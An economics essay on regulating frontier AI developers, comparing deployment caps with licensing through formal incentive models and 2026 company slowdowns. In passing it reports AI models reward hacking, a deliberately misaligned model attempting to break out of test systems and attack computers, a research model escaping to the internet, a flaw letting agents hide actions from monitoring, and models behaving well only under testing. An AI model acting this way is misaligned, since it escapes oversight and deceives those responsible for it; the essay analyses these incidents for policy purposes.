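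For example, suppose an hour of work is worth 10 to the employer, and *t* hours on a side project are worth 12*t* − *t*² to the employee, so another hour on the project is worth 12 − 2*t*. An employee on a commission of 2 per hour spends five hours on the project. Those hours are worth 35 to the employee but would have been worth 50 at work, so a ban makes sense. An employee on a commission of 9 per hour spends 1.5 hours on the project. That time is worth 15.75 on the project and 15 at work, so the employer should allow it.

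Employers can pay high commissions only when they can measure performance well, so employees whose work is hard to measure should face more restrictions. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that this explains much of the rigidity of bureaucracies. The same reasoning is the best theoretical argument for deployment limits, since a regulator that can't reward safety effort might still increase it by restricting the activities that compete with it.

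In the model, the employer can be right to ban a personal project that is worth more per hour than one it allows, because people would spend too long on the banned one. If AI works the same way, the deployments that most need a limit may include some of the most useful ones.

However, the argument assumes that the tasks compete. Holmstrom and Milgrom list this among their caveats, since for most of the paper they treat all activities as equal substitutes, which rules out one activity making another easier or more worthwhile. That assumption is reasonable for personal phone calls and office work but doubtful for deployment and safety, because a developer with a hundred million users has far more to lose from a faulty model than one with a thousand.

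The effect of a cap depends on how deployment and safety work interact in the developer's own costs and benefits. The formula for the teacher's commission includes how the two skills interact in the teacher's costs (*C*₁₂), but not how they interact in their value to the school. Similarly, the public cares more about a model's safety when more people use it, but this affects the developer's effort only if the developer also gains more from safety when use is wider.

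### A model of a capped developer

A small model can include both effects. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has estimated its parameters for a real company. A developer chooses a number of deployments *q* and an amount of safety effort *e* to maximize

*pq* + *be* + β*qe* − ½*q*² − ½*e*² − *kqe*

- *p* is the revenue from each deployment.
- *b* is a fixed private return to safety, such as a reputation that helps with hiring. It does not depend on how much the company deploys.
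- β is a private return that grows with deployments, because the same effort prevents failures in each of them.
- *k* is the degree to which deployment and safety compete for staff, computing power and attention.
- The two squared terms make each activity more expensive the more of it the company does.

Hold deployments fixed for a moment. Another unit of safety effort brings in *b* + β*q* and costs *e* + *kq*. The developer adds effort until the two are equal:

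*e* = *b* + (β − *k*)*q*

The same reasoning for deployments gives *q* = *p* + (β − *k*)*e*. Solving the two equations together gives the developer's choice when no cap applies:

*q* = [*p* + (β − *k*)*b*] / [1 − (β − *k*)²]

*e* = [*b* + (β − *k*)*p*] / [1 − (β − *k*)²]

This holds as long as β − *k* lies between −1 and 1 and both solutions are positive. If the formula for effort gives a negative number, the developer makes no effort and deploys *p*.

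Now a regulator sets a cap *Q* below the number of deployments the developer would have chosen. The developer deploys *Q*, and its effort is

*e* = max(0, *b* + (β − *k*)*Q*)

Each deployment therefore displaces *k* − β units of safety effort, so *k* − β plays the role that *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ played for the teacher. A tighter cap raises effort only if *k* is greater than β and *b* is positive. If β is greater than *k*, each deployment adds to effort, so a tighter cap reduces effort.

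Suppose that each deployment causes 5 units of expected harm if the developer makes no safety effort, and that each unit of effort reduces this harm by 1 unit. Total expected harm from *q* deployments at effort level *e* is then *q*(5 − *e*). The examples below use three different developers.

| | Without a cap | With a cap |
|---|---|---|
| **Example A:** safety competes with deployment (*p* = 10, *b* = 6, β = 0, *k* = 0.5) | *q* = 9.33, *e* = 1.33, harm 34.2 | *Q* = 6, *e* = 3, harm 12 |
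| **Example B:** safety pays off through deployment (*p* = 6, *b* = 0, β = 0.5, *k* = 0) | *q* = 8, *e* = 4, harm 8 | *Q* = 4, *e* = 2, harm 12 |
| **Example C:** the developer gains nothing from safety (*p* = 10, *b* = 0, β = 0, *k* = 0.5) | *q* = 10, *e* = 0, harm 50 | *Q* = 6, *e* = 0, harm 30 |

In Example A, the cap cuts deployments by about a third and harm by about two-thirds. If effort had stayed at 1.33, harm would have fallen only to 22, so the extra effort accounts for almost half of the reduction in harm.

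Even so, a cap can never raise this developer's effort above its fixed private return, *b* = 6, because effort approaches *b* as the cap approaches zero. If the private return is smaller, a mild cap may not raise effort at all. If *b* were 3, the developer would make no safety effort without a cap or with a cap of 8, and would start only once the cap fell below 6.

The cap in Example B backfires. It halves the number of deployments, but the developer also halves its effort, so the harm from each deployment triples. With effort at half of *Q*, total harm is

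*Q*(5 − ½*Q*)

This equals 8 at *Q* = 8, where the cap has no effect. As the cap tightens, it rises to a peak of 12.5 at *Q* = 5, then falls back to 8 at *Q* = 2. Any cap between 2 and 8 therefore makes things worse, and only a cap below 2, which cuts deployments by more than 75%, makes them better.

This is a problem for a regulator that prefers to start with a mild cap. If it lowered the cap from 8 to 7 and then to 6, harm would rise from 8 to 10.5 and then to 12. The regulator might give up on caps, or it might blame the developer and tighten the cap a little more, which would raise harm again. A severe cap would reduce harm, but it would also deprive the public of most of the technology's benefits, which the model leaves out.

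In Example C, the developer gets nothing from safety, so no cap can induce any safety effort. Harm still falls from 50 to 30, in proportion to the number of deployments. A regulator that believes developers are like this can still have a good reason to impose a cap, but should not expect it to make them more careful.

Some harm does not grow with the number of deployments. If thieves steal an AI model, the damage may be the same whether the developer had ten customers or ten thousand. When total harm depends only on effort, a cap at any level increases harm from the developer in Example B, because the lower volume no longer offsets the lower effort. The economic model also assumes a single developer, so no rival can serve the customers it turns away. It treats the private return as fixed, although a regulator might raise it, for example by threatening to revoke a license.

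### Two kinds of safety work

Example A is a fair description of per-deployment care. If each of *q* deployments needs *e* hours of testing, the developer needs *q* × *e* hours, which is the form of the *kqe* term. A company with more releases has to pay for more testing hours or test each release less thoroughly.

Monitoring is a real cost of this kind. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that watches models as they work during training and testing, and alerts staff if one tries to break out or steal data. It uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, though this varies a lot. At that rate, a job that needs 1,000 chips would need about 200 more for monitoring, and one that needs 10,000 would need about 2,000 more. A company that ran fewer jobs could use the computing power it saved to monitor each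 one more closely. It could also use that power for something else, so effort rises only if *b* is positive.

The private return on per-deployment care can also grow with the number of deployments, since each failure the developer prevents may help it avoid a lawsuit or keep a customer. If this return were larger than the cost of the care, β would exceed *k* and the developer would behave more like Example B. Moral hazard makes this less likely, because the developer pays for all of the care but suffers only part of the harm.

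Example B fits shared safety investment. A better training method costs about the same to invent whether the developer sells the model to ten customers or ten million, so *k* is small. The gain from fewer failures grows with each customer, so β is positive. A cap leaves the developer with a smaller market from which to recover the cost.

OpenAI's work on GPT-6 Astra probably included a good deal of safety work that is worth more the more widely a model is deployed. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) compares Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on very hard hacking tasks, where a model could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra never did, though a model that recognized the traps as traps would also score zero. OpenAI credits several long-running projects, from changes early in training to more careful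 grading later on. Every copy of Astra benefits from these projects, so they were worth more to a company that expected to sell the model widely. It is unknown how much less OpenAI would have spent under a cap.

The two examples don't match the two kinds of work exactly. A researcher inventing a training method can't also check next week's release, so shared investment competes with deployment for people as well. And most developers do both kinds of work at once, so a capped developer might test each release more thoroughly but spend less on better methods. An inspector would notice the extra tests more easily than the missing research and might conclude that the cap had worked.

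### The slowdowns of 2026

With no lasting government cap to study, the closest evidence comes from times when companies slowed themselves down. Several did so in 2026.

Anthropic's first slowdown came in April. The company trains its models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on simulated tasks, called environments, and earns rewards for doing well. Flawed environments can teach a model to collect the reward without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. (The economics of teachers' pay may apply here too. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) uses Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to argue that models will neglect whatever their training doesn't score.) According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by spring the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them.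 Automated checks flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to judge each one, and problems arrived faster than staff could fix them.

Anthropic then froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the review process and asked the environments' creators to test and repair them. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments in use and put them back only after someone had fixed them.

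This looks a lot like Example A. Each environment had been getting less care because there were more environments than reviewers could keep up with, and care recovered once the volume stopped growing. The vetting also seems to have mattered. When Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments open to reward hacking, the model tried to break out of simulated test systems and attack other computers, which the company's released models did not do to the same degree. But the freeze limited training tasks, not deployments, and management told staff what to do with the time, whereas a government cap would free up time without controlling how the company used it.

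Also in April, Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers moved from training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. These changes began before the company learned in July that its models had broken into outside systems, so they weren't a response to those incidents.

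The transfers are good evidence that *k* is above zero at Anthropic, since the same engineers could work on products or on security. They don't show that *k* is larger than β, which determines whether a cap would help. They also show that the number of engineers is a poor measure of safety. The office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman, pointed out in a letter that, by Anthropic's own account, the earliest break-in happened that same April and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic acknowledges that its security effort had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organizations. It later wrote that its audits before release had given no warning of misbehavior this severe.

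The summer pauses came after the incidents. Anthropic stopped training on higher-risk environments for several weeks while it built a classifier that detects attempts to escape. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks, and delayed its largest planned run until August 28. OpenAI used the time to isolate its systems from the internet, extend its monitoring and set stricter standards for model behavior, which it said greatly set back its research.

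OpenAI's safety and alignment work stopped along with its other research. OpenAI had to move each piece of research to a more secure environment before it could resume, so it moved the safety and alignment work first. A limit on training or computing power could also hinder safety work, since safety researchers need to train and run models too.

In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company paused again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes how OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, and OpenAI fixed these before resuming training on October 1.

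Anthropic slowed down again on November 30, this time without a new incident. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the first stage of training its next model would be delayed by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It had also fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

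Each time, the company slowed some of its work and did more on safety. Taken at face value, this favors Example A.

### Why voluntary pauses are weak evidence about caps

The summer pauses don't show that a slowdown leads to more safety work, because the incidents could have caused both. A developer has much more to gain from safety just after its model has hacked another company, which the formal model represents as a rise in *b*.

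Suppose a scandal raises the fixed private return in Example A from 6 to 8, and no regulator acts. The developer cuts its deployments from 9.33 to 8 and triples its effort from 1.33 to 4. A cap of 8 without the scandal would have raised effort only to 2, so the slowdown accounts for a quarter of the increase and the scandal's direct effect accounts for the rest. Someone who saw only the changes in deployments and effort might credit the slowdown for the whole increase.

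The pauses were also short. When OpenAI stopped training for two weeks, it still planned to release Astra, so a better training method was worth about as much to it as before. A lasting cap would lower that value. A short pause frees up engineers without much reducing what the company gains from shared safety investment. Even a developer that would do less safety work under a permanent cap, as in Example B, might do more during a pause, so a few weeks of data could not show whether a permanent cap would lead a developer to do more or less.

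The companies also chose what to pause. Anthropic paused the higher-risk environments and OpenAI paused work that its security team needed to examine, so they slowed down where it would help most. A regulator with less information might cap something that hardly competes with safety work. The pauses were also mostly in training, and Anthropic kept releasing updated models between the summer incidents and the November announcement, according to Scripps News.

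Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public and openly disagreed about pausing. Anthropic argued that it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Members of Congress were also asking questions. Because of these other pressures, it is hard to say how much of the safety work came from having more time and how much from wanting to reassure investors and politicians.

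The November delay avoids some of these problems. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei said no specific incident or concern had prompted it. But he announced it 11 days after Anthropic's stock market debut, in an essay that called for laws to slow AI development. A company that wants such laws has a reason to show that a delay is bearable and useful. Competitors and officials were also still reacting to the summer's incidents, so *b* may well have been unusually high.

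Almost all of this evidence comes from the companies, and outsiders have checked only some of it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier that year. One would have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

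Companies that slowed down voluntarily are also a selected sample. They are probably the ones with the most to gain from safety, because of their reputations, staff or recent accidents. An imposed cap would also apply to companies that chose not to slow down. Their private returns from safety are probably lower, and in the model a developer with little private return does little or no extra safety work under a cap, however much time the cap gives it.

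## Does a license give better incentives than a cap?

When a developer gains nothing from safety, a cap cannot make it careful, but a license might, because a regulator can revoke the license. A company that could lose its business through carelessness has a reason to be careful, even when its reputation and the courts give it none.

A plain cap carries no such threat, since it restricts careful and careless companies alike. (A regulator could lower the limit for companies it catches being careless, but then the limit works like a license.)

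Licensing also keeps some companies out from the start. A medical board examines doctors before they treat anyone, and it can revoke their licenses later if they treat people badly. Screening and revocation work differently, and an AI license could do one well and the other badly.

### Screening out bad sellers

Leland (1979), in *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing*, asked whether a minimum standard can fix a market in which buyers can't judge quality. The economist George Akerlof had earlier pointed out that such markets tend to lose their best sellers.

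Suppose three companies sell products that are worth 2, 6 and 10 to a buyer and cost 1, 5 and 7 to supply. Buyers can't tell the products apart, so they pay the average value of 6. The best company can't cover its cost of 7, so it leaves. The average then falls to 4, which is below the middle company's cost of 5, so it leaves too. Only the worst product remains, and the market produces a total gain of 2 − 1 = 1.

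Now suppose the government licenses only companies whose product is worth at least 6. Buyers pay 8, the average value of the products still on the market. Both licensed companies cover their costs, and the total gain is (6 − 5) + (10 − 7) = 4.

Leland found that a minimum standard increases welfare in some cases but is not generally the best possible solution. In the example, if buyers could see quality, they would pay 2, 6 and 10, all three companies would sell, and the total gain would be 5. Certification can get closer to that result because it informs buyers without banning any company. According to a summary on the blog Healthcare Economist, Leland acknowledged that options like certification would probably be better than licensing.

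Metzger, in a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, showed that the argument also depends on costs. If suppliers' opportunity costs fall as quality rises, quality may not be too low without licensing, and licensing may not help. Leland's case seems closer to the truth for AI, because careful development takes more time and money.

The bigger difference between AI and Leland's markets is that AI can hurt people other than the buyer. Certification relies on buyers caring about quality, and a customer who wants cheap code may not care whether the same model could help a stranger build a weapon. The economist Jonathan Berk, quoted in Stanford GSB (2018), argues that standards can leave consumers worse off even when they drive out charlatans, because standards reduce competition and prices were already lower to reflect the risk of hiring a charlatan. His argument has the same problem,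 because a lower price may compensate customers for that risk but doesn't compensate bystanders.

The evidence on ordinary occupational licensing is discouraging. Kleiner and Soltas (2022) studied occupations that some US states license and others don't. They estimate that licensing raised wages, reduced employment and cut the occupation's surplus, the total gain to its workers and customers, by an average of 12%. Customers valued the licensed services more, but this offset only 80% of the increase in prices. The results were better for occupations that more states license, so the average may be a poor guide to licensing surgeons. The estimates also cover only workers and customers, while the main reason to license AI developers is to protect everyone else.

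### Studying for the test

Screening can catch gross carelessness. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI, describes how an American company began selling a liquid version of a common strep drug in 1937. Its laboratory had checked the flavor, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had checked whether the liquid was toxic. It contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year, Congress required companies to show the government that new drugs were safe before selling them.

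A toxicity test would have caught that mistake, partly because a poison can't adapt to the test. AI developers, however, can train their models to pass. Suppose careful developers pass a licensing test 95% of the time and careless ones pass 40% of the time. A regulator who initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless should be about 70% confident that one that passes is careful. If careless developers then train their models on similar tests until they pass 90% of the time, that confidence should be only about 51%. The regulator would then learn almost nothing from a pass, although every applicant would have spent money on the test.

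License applicants put their effort into what the test measures, like the teachers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example who are paid based on their students' test scores. A pass mark also gives applicants no reason to exceed it.

Some requirements improve a company's later work even if the company meets them only to pass. *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing* (Shapiro 1986) treats a license as a rule that professionals must get a minimum amount of training. Training helps with moral hazard because it raises the quality of work that professionals are willing to do when nobody can check it, presumably because it makes good work easier. For example, a surgeon who learned to tie sutures properly only to pass an exam still knows how to do it afterward.

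The AI equivalent would be to require shared safety investment, such as a secure data center or a system that monitors models in use. Once a company has paid for the monitoring system, each further check costs less, so the company has less reason to skip it. An inspector can also confirm that the system exists, but not how seriously staff take its warnings.

However, Shapiro's results give a regulator reason for caution. Licensing may increase the total gain if customers can't observe how much professionals have invested in training, but if they can, it makes some people worse off and nobody better off. Under certification, professionals may overinvest in training to impress customers. Both licensing and certification favor customers who care a lot about quality over those who would accept lower quality for a lower price.

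### When is the threat of revocation enough?

A customer who gets a bad hamburger rarely sues, but may not come back. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the fear of losing customers keeps a company honest about quality that a court would struggle to judge. A company that cheats saves money once but loses its future profits, so it stays honest only if those profits are worth more than the saving. If competition has pushed the price down to cost, the company has no future profits to lose, so it cheats. In their model, this happens even though every customer learns of the cheating by the next period.

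Many victims of an AI disaster would not be the developer's customers, so they couldn't punish it by buying from someone else. A regulator can impose a similar loss by revoking a license. But regulators don't catch every safety lapse, and the closest model of imperfect detection is about employers.

Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, studied workers whose employer catches them shirking only some of the time and fires those it catches. A worker doesn't shirk if the chance of getting caught times the loss from being fired is at least as large as the effort saved.

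The same reasoning works for a license. Suppose the license brings in a profit of *v* per period before the developer pays for care, which costs *c*. If the developer skips the care, the regulator catches it with probability π and revokes the license from the next period on. The discount factor δ is what a dollar next period is worth today. A careful developer earns *v* − *c* in each period, so its future profits are worth

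δ(*v* − *c*)/(1 − δ)

Skipping care for one period saves *c* but creates a chance π of losing all of this. The developer therefore takes care if

*c* ≤ [δπ/(1 − δ)](*v* − *c*)

(Shapiro and Stiglitz's condition takes this form if workers never leave for other reasons and get nothing while unemployed.)

If care costs 2, the discount factor is 0.9 and the regulator catches 10% of neglect, the condition becomes 2 ≤ 0.9(*v* − 2), so *v* must be at least 4.22. A developer whose license brings in 4 would make a profit of 2 by being careful, but would earn more by being careless.

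The required profit depends heavily on the circumstances:

| Circumstances | Smallest *v* at which the developer takes care |
|---|---|
| As above | 4.22 |
| Care costs 1 instead of 2 | 2.11 |
| The regulator catches 1% of neglect instead of 10% | 24.2 |
| The developer has a 20% chance per period of going out of business anyway | 9.78 |
| A careful developer has a 5% chance per period of losing its license by mistake | 8.44 |

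The 1% case shows that revocation does not solve the problem of verifying safety effort. If neglect leaves no evidence, the threat of losing the license barely deters it. A license still requires less information than a rule ordering developers to be careful, because the regulator only has to prove a lapse occasionally.

A company that expects to go out of business has little to lose if its license is revoked. A developer that is falling behind its competitors, or thinks it has one chance to overtake them, may risk its license when a comfortable market leader would not.

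Mistakes have a similar effect. In the last row, a careless developer has a 10% chance of losing its license and a careful one has a 5% chance. Care now reduces the risk by only five percentage points, and the license is worth less because even careful companies may lose it. This is a reason to worry about orders like the one against Claude Fable 5, which was issued despite months of work on safeguards.

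Shapiro and Stiglitz add that firing does not punish a worker who can immediately get an equally good job. A developer that lost its license might likewise sell its model to a licensed competitor at full price, or its founders might start a new company with the same staff. The regulator would have to restrict both for revocation to be a penalty.

### How a cap weakens a license

A regulator might want both a license and a cap, but a cap reduces the profit that the developer would lose if it lost its license. Suppose the license brings in *v* = 6 per period. At a 10% detection rate, the developer saves 2 by skipping care but risks an expected loss of 3.6, so it takes care. If a cap cuts *v* to 3, the expected loss falls to 0.9, and care is no longer worthwhile unless the regulator raises the detection rate to about 22%.

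This assumes that care costs the same under a cap, which is roughly true of safety investments shared across deployments. But the total cost of care taken separately for each deployment falls when there are fewer deployments. If the cap halved the cost of care along with the profit, the developer would save 1 by not taking care but expect to lose 1.8, so it would stay careful. A cap is therefore most likely to undermine a license when safety depends on large investments that don't shrink with the number of customers.

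It also assumes that the price doesn't change. If a regulator caps only one company, that company's customers can go elsewhere, so it can't charge much more. But a limit on the whole industry makes AI scarcer, so prices rise. Suppose the developer earned its 6 by selling six units at a profit of 1 each, and the limit lets it sell only three. It will stay careful if its profit per unit rises to at least 1.41. If the profit per unit more than doubles, the license becomes more valuable, so the limit strengthens the threat of losing it.

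The best-known argument that limits on competition can make companies more careful concerns banks. *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000) describes a bank that can invest prudently or gamble with its depositors' money. The gamble pays the bank more if it succeeds. If it fails, the depositors or their insurer bear the losses, and the regulator closes the bank. The bank then loses its franchise value, which is the profit it would have earned in the future. Competition reduces that value, and with enough competition the bank does better by gambling.

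Governments usually respond by making banks hold more of their own capital. This gives a bank more to lose if a gamble fails, but capital is expensive, so the requirement also reduces future profits and brings back some of the temptation to gamble. Hellmann and colleagues recommend adding a ceiling on the interest banks may pay depositors. The ceiling stops a bank that plans to gamble from attracting its competitors' deposits by offering a little more interest, and this makes every bank's franchise worth more. They note that the United States abolished its ceiling before the savings and loan crisis, which cost an estimated $180 billion, although other things changed too.

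An interest ceiling raises a bank's profit on each deposit without directly limiting how many deposits it takes. But a cap on AI use cuts sales, so it raises profits only if prices rise enough. The banking model also assumes that the regulator sees every failed gamble at the end of the period. An AI regulator might not see neglect for years, so putting the same amount of profit at risk would give a developer less incentive to take care.

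A regulator that relies on profits to keep developers careful has to let them earn large profits. Customers pay for the extra safety, as they do in banking. Bank depositors earn less interest, and AI users would pay higher prices.

### Could a regulator approve AI models like drugs or aircraft?

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an early case for licensing the most capable models. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers can't reliably prevent misuse after release, and that abilities spread quickly once they exist. They doubted that companies would regulate themselves well enough, and proposed that governments set safety standards, require developers to report what they are doing, and enforce the standards, possibly by requiring licenses to deploy models and perhaps to develop them. They also warned that a badly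 balanced system could stifle innovation or move too slowly to keep up with AI.

*Certified Safe* (2024) fills in the details, using the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. Any model above a large computing threshold would go through the same process:

1. Before training, the developer gets authorization. It describes the model, estimates how its abilities will develop, and shows that the agreed safety and security measures are in place.
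2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the regulator lists the requirements for deployment. The developer plans an experiment to demonstrate each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments, and the regulator checks the results against the list.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card, which says how the developer may deploy it and what safety measures must continue.

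The proposal cites the FAA's record as evidence that such a system can work. It counts only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and its publication, with over ten million flights a year. That record is impressive, but pilots, airlines and air traffic control contributed to it as well as certification. The count also leaves out deaths abroad, including those in the 2018 and 2019 crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX jets, a model the FAA had certified.

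Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, are more doubtful. They study approval regulation, in which the regulator requires tests and can veto a product based on the results. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs this way, and Carpenter and Ezell think it works because of conditions that frontier AI mostly doesn't meet yet.

A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but developers and their customers can retrain an AI model on new data or connect it to new tools, and either change can make it more dangerous. Requiring a new approval for every change would give the regulator far too much to do, but if no change required one, a company could get a harmless version approved and then change it.

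Drug testers also know roughly what to look for. Liver damage is a familiar side effect that doctors can measure, and trials have enough patients to estimate how common it is. AI testers have no such sample of catastrophes, and some catastrophes may be of a kind nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior, to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before 2008, which didn't include a bad enough fall in house prices. They also mention the problem of models that behave well only during tests.

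AI models also differ from drugs in when they can cause harm. A failed drug left in a laboratory harms almost nobody, but thieves can steal a model before its release. The Hugging Face breach strengthens this objection because it began during testing, before the developer would have had to apply for approval. *Certified Safe* partly answers the objection by requiring permission before training, but it lists unapproved internal deployment as one of the main difficulties with its plan.

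Enforcement takes a lot of people even in established industries. Carpenter and Ezell report that US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. They also cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 31% of their commitments to do follow-up studies five years after approval. An AI license that depended on promises about future monitoring could have the same problem.

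These objections show that copying the FDA would be a mistake, but they are weaker against licensing in general. Carpenter and Ezell themselves say that theirs is not an impossibility result. Few companies can afford to train frontier models, and the computing power they need is hard to hide, so a regulator could probably find the companies it had to license. The FDA also took decades to develop. A 1906 law let the government remove bad drugs from the market, premarket review began in the 1930s, and the requirement to prove that drugs work came in 1962. AI regulators could learn gradually in the same way, unless the first serious lesson is a catastrophe that is hard to recover from.

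Carpenter and Ezell explain why drug companies cooperate with the FDA. The FDA demands more evidence than the companies would collect on their own, so they run more tests. They also expect to apply again, since new drugs are more profitable than old ones, partly because of patents. A good reputation at the FDA could bring them faster approvals later. AI developers replace their leading models much more often than drug companies replace their leading drugs, so they would have at least as much reason to stay on good terms with their regulator.

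### Incumbents and capture

Licensing can protect established companies from competition. An application that costs $50 million would take 0.1% of annual revenue from a company with $50 billion in revenue and 10% from one with $500 million. In Leland's model, a profession that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high. In the example with three companies, the best company earns 1 when the standard is 6, because it sells at the average value of 8. If it got the standard raised to 10, it would be the only seller and earn 3, but the total gain would fall from 4 to 3.

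Some supporters of licensing work at leading AI companies. *Certified Safe* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the supporters of approval regulation, and *Frontier AI Regulation* has contributors employed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Given this support, a regulator shouldn't let the leading companies choose the standard. But the support doesn't show that licensing is a bad idea, since people who build AI may have good reasons to worry about it.

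*Certified Safe* proposes a computing threshold that would exempt most small companies. The threshold wouldn't help a new company trying to compete at the frontier, where extra competition would reduce prices most. A regulator also usually has to trade off encouraging new companies against keeping licenses valuable, because competition would remove the profits that make companies afraid to lose their licenses.

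Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control, is a more serious problem. AI regulators are vulnerable because most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them, or may want to. For example, Anthropic has agreed to work with the government on standards. Its knowledge of its own models may lead to better standards, but its competitors have reason to wonder whether those standards will suit Anthropic best.

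A regulator can favor some companies without being corrupt. If a good reputation with the regulator speeds up approval, as Carpenter and Ezell say it does for drugs, companies that have applied before have an advantage over those that haven't. Published standards and written reasons for each decision would help outsiders notice when this goes too far, but the informal American system has neither so far.

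Regulatory capture is also a danger without licenses, since companies can lobby over caps and disclosure rules too. But a cap written into a statute as a number gives officials less room to do favors than a license that depends on their judgment of whether a company is safe enough.

### Would a government revoke a license it depends on?

Suppose a regulator catches a developer being careless, but hospitals, banks and the army use the developer's model every day. Revoking the license would harm them as well as the developer, and the developer knows this.

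In the formula, the chance of losing the license is the chance that the regulator notices neglect multiplied by the chance that the government then acts. With a license worth 6 per period, care costing 2 and a 10% detection rate, the developer takes care only if it believes the government is at least 56% likely to act. If the license were worth 12, a 22% chance would be enough. A larger developer has more to lose, but the government probably also depends on it more, and the theory doesn't establish which effect is stronger.

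Bank regulation is a discouraging precedent. In Hellmann and colleagues' model, the regulator always closes a failed bank, but they also report the view that formal deposit insurance makes little difference because governments bail out banks in a crisis anyway.

The Fable suspension is some evidence to the contrary, since the US government did act against a leading developer. But the government backed down after 18 days, and Anthropic's customers could use its older models or a competitor's in the meantime. The government has not shown that it would act against a developer nobody could replace.

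A common suggestion is to require a deposit that a company forfeits if it is careless. Shapiro and Stiglitz point out that when workers post such deposits, an employer who gets to keep the money has a reason to accuse honest workers of shirking. A government that revokes a license collects no deposit and loses tax revenue and a useful service. It therefore has less reason to accuse a company falsely, but more reason to overlook real carelessness.

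Developers are more likely to believe that the government will impose a milder penalty, such as a suspension. In the example with a license worth 6, an eight-period suspension would be enough to make the developer careful if the government were certain to impose it. That is still very long if a period is a year. A suspension of a few weeks would matter much less, unless customers left for good.

The regulator could also license each model separately. It could then refuse to approve the next model without switching off the one hospitals already use. This is far easier for the government to carry out than a full revocation, so the threat is more believable, and it still hurts a developer whose profits depend on having the newest model. It would do little to restrain a developer that could earn enough by using the unapproved model internally.

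## Which quantity should be limited, and how do developers adapt?

A developer that faces a limit on one quantity will usually expand whatever the limit leaves free. For public use, it has several numbers to choose from:

total tokens = releases × users per release × tokens per user

Expected harm from public use is the total number of tokens times the average harm per token. If a regulator halves the number of releases and each remaining model attracts twice as many users, the total stays the same. The formula also leaves out everything a developer does with a model before releasing it.

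| Quantity limited | How a regulator measures it | How closely it tracks danger | What tends to grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases per year | Public launches, given a definition of a new model | Loosely, since one release may add far more danger than another | The step between releases, and internal deployment |
| Users | Account records | Fairly well for ordinary failures, poorly for a single disaster | Use per user |
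| Requests or tokens | Billing records | Better than users for ordinary failures, still poorly for a single disaster | Work done per request, and the ability of the model behind each token |
| Computing power | Chip counts and meters | Moderately well for what a developer could build | Efficiency of algorithms and data |
| Capability gained per period | Tests, or how well a model predicts text | Most directly, if the measure is good | Abilities the measure misses |

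### Fewer releases, bigger steps

A limit on releases has to define what counts as a release, because developers update models constantly. Once that is defined, the limit encourages developers to make fewer and larger releases.

Suppose a developer's models gain *G* units of capability in a year, spread evenly over *r* releases, and the limit doesn't slow the underlying research. Each release is then a step of *G*/*r*. If the risk from a step grows with the square of its size, the year's total risk is

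*r* × (*G*/*r*)² = *G*²/*r*

With *G* = 12, four releases create a total risk of 36 and two create 72, so halving the number of releases doubles the risk. But if risk is proportional to step size, the limit doesn't change the total, and if every release carries the same risk, the limit halves it. Nobody has measured which of these assumptions is closest to the truth. Small steps probably help, since developers often discover a fault only when people start using a model, though a developer with fewer releases can test each one for longer.

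A limit on users favors customers who use the model heavily. Suppose 1,000 customers use a million tokens a day each and another 100 use 50 million each, for a total of 6 billion. If a regulator allows only 100 customers, the developer will probably keep the heavy ones, who pay the most. The number of customers then falls by 91%, but use falls by only about 17%. The remaining customers may also take up the freed computing power.

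A limit on use avoids this, and the billing records behind request quotas make it practical. But a limit on requests favors long ones, since a request for a recipe counts as much as one that sets an AI agent to work for hours. Tokens are a better unit, although a token from the most capable model uses up as much of the limit as one from the weakest.

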